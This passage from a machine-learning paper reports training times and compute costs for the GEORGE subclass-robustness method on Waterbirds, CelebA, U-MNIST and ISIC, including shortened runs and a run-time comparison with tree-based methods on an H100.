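The experiments used one V100 graphics processor, or four for CelebA. The shortened runs trained the second network for about 26 minutes on Waterbirds and 36 minutes on CelebA, or 29% and 20% of its usual time. These runs kept more than 70% of the gain and took 1.3 times as long as ERM in total. A shortened run on U-MNIST achieved the same result by also fixing the number of clusters at five and lowering the learning rate earlier.

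Pretrained embeddings also save time because there is no first network to train. On CelebA, computing and clustering the BiT embeddings took 46 minutes. With 179 minutes for the second network, the total would be about 1.3 times as long as ERM takes. Clustering is slower than usual here because the vectors have 2,048 dimensions, but it would take less than 7 minutes with a fixed number of clusters.

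Garg and colleagues compared run times on a newer processor, an H100. GEORGE took 113 minutes on Waterbirds and 337 on CelebA, while their trees took 28 and 42. The trees are faster because their first stage lasts only one to three epochs, and on CelebA each later epoch uses only a small sample of the images. On ISIC, where the trees train on all the images, the difference was much smaller: GEORGE took 130 minutes and the trees took 106.
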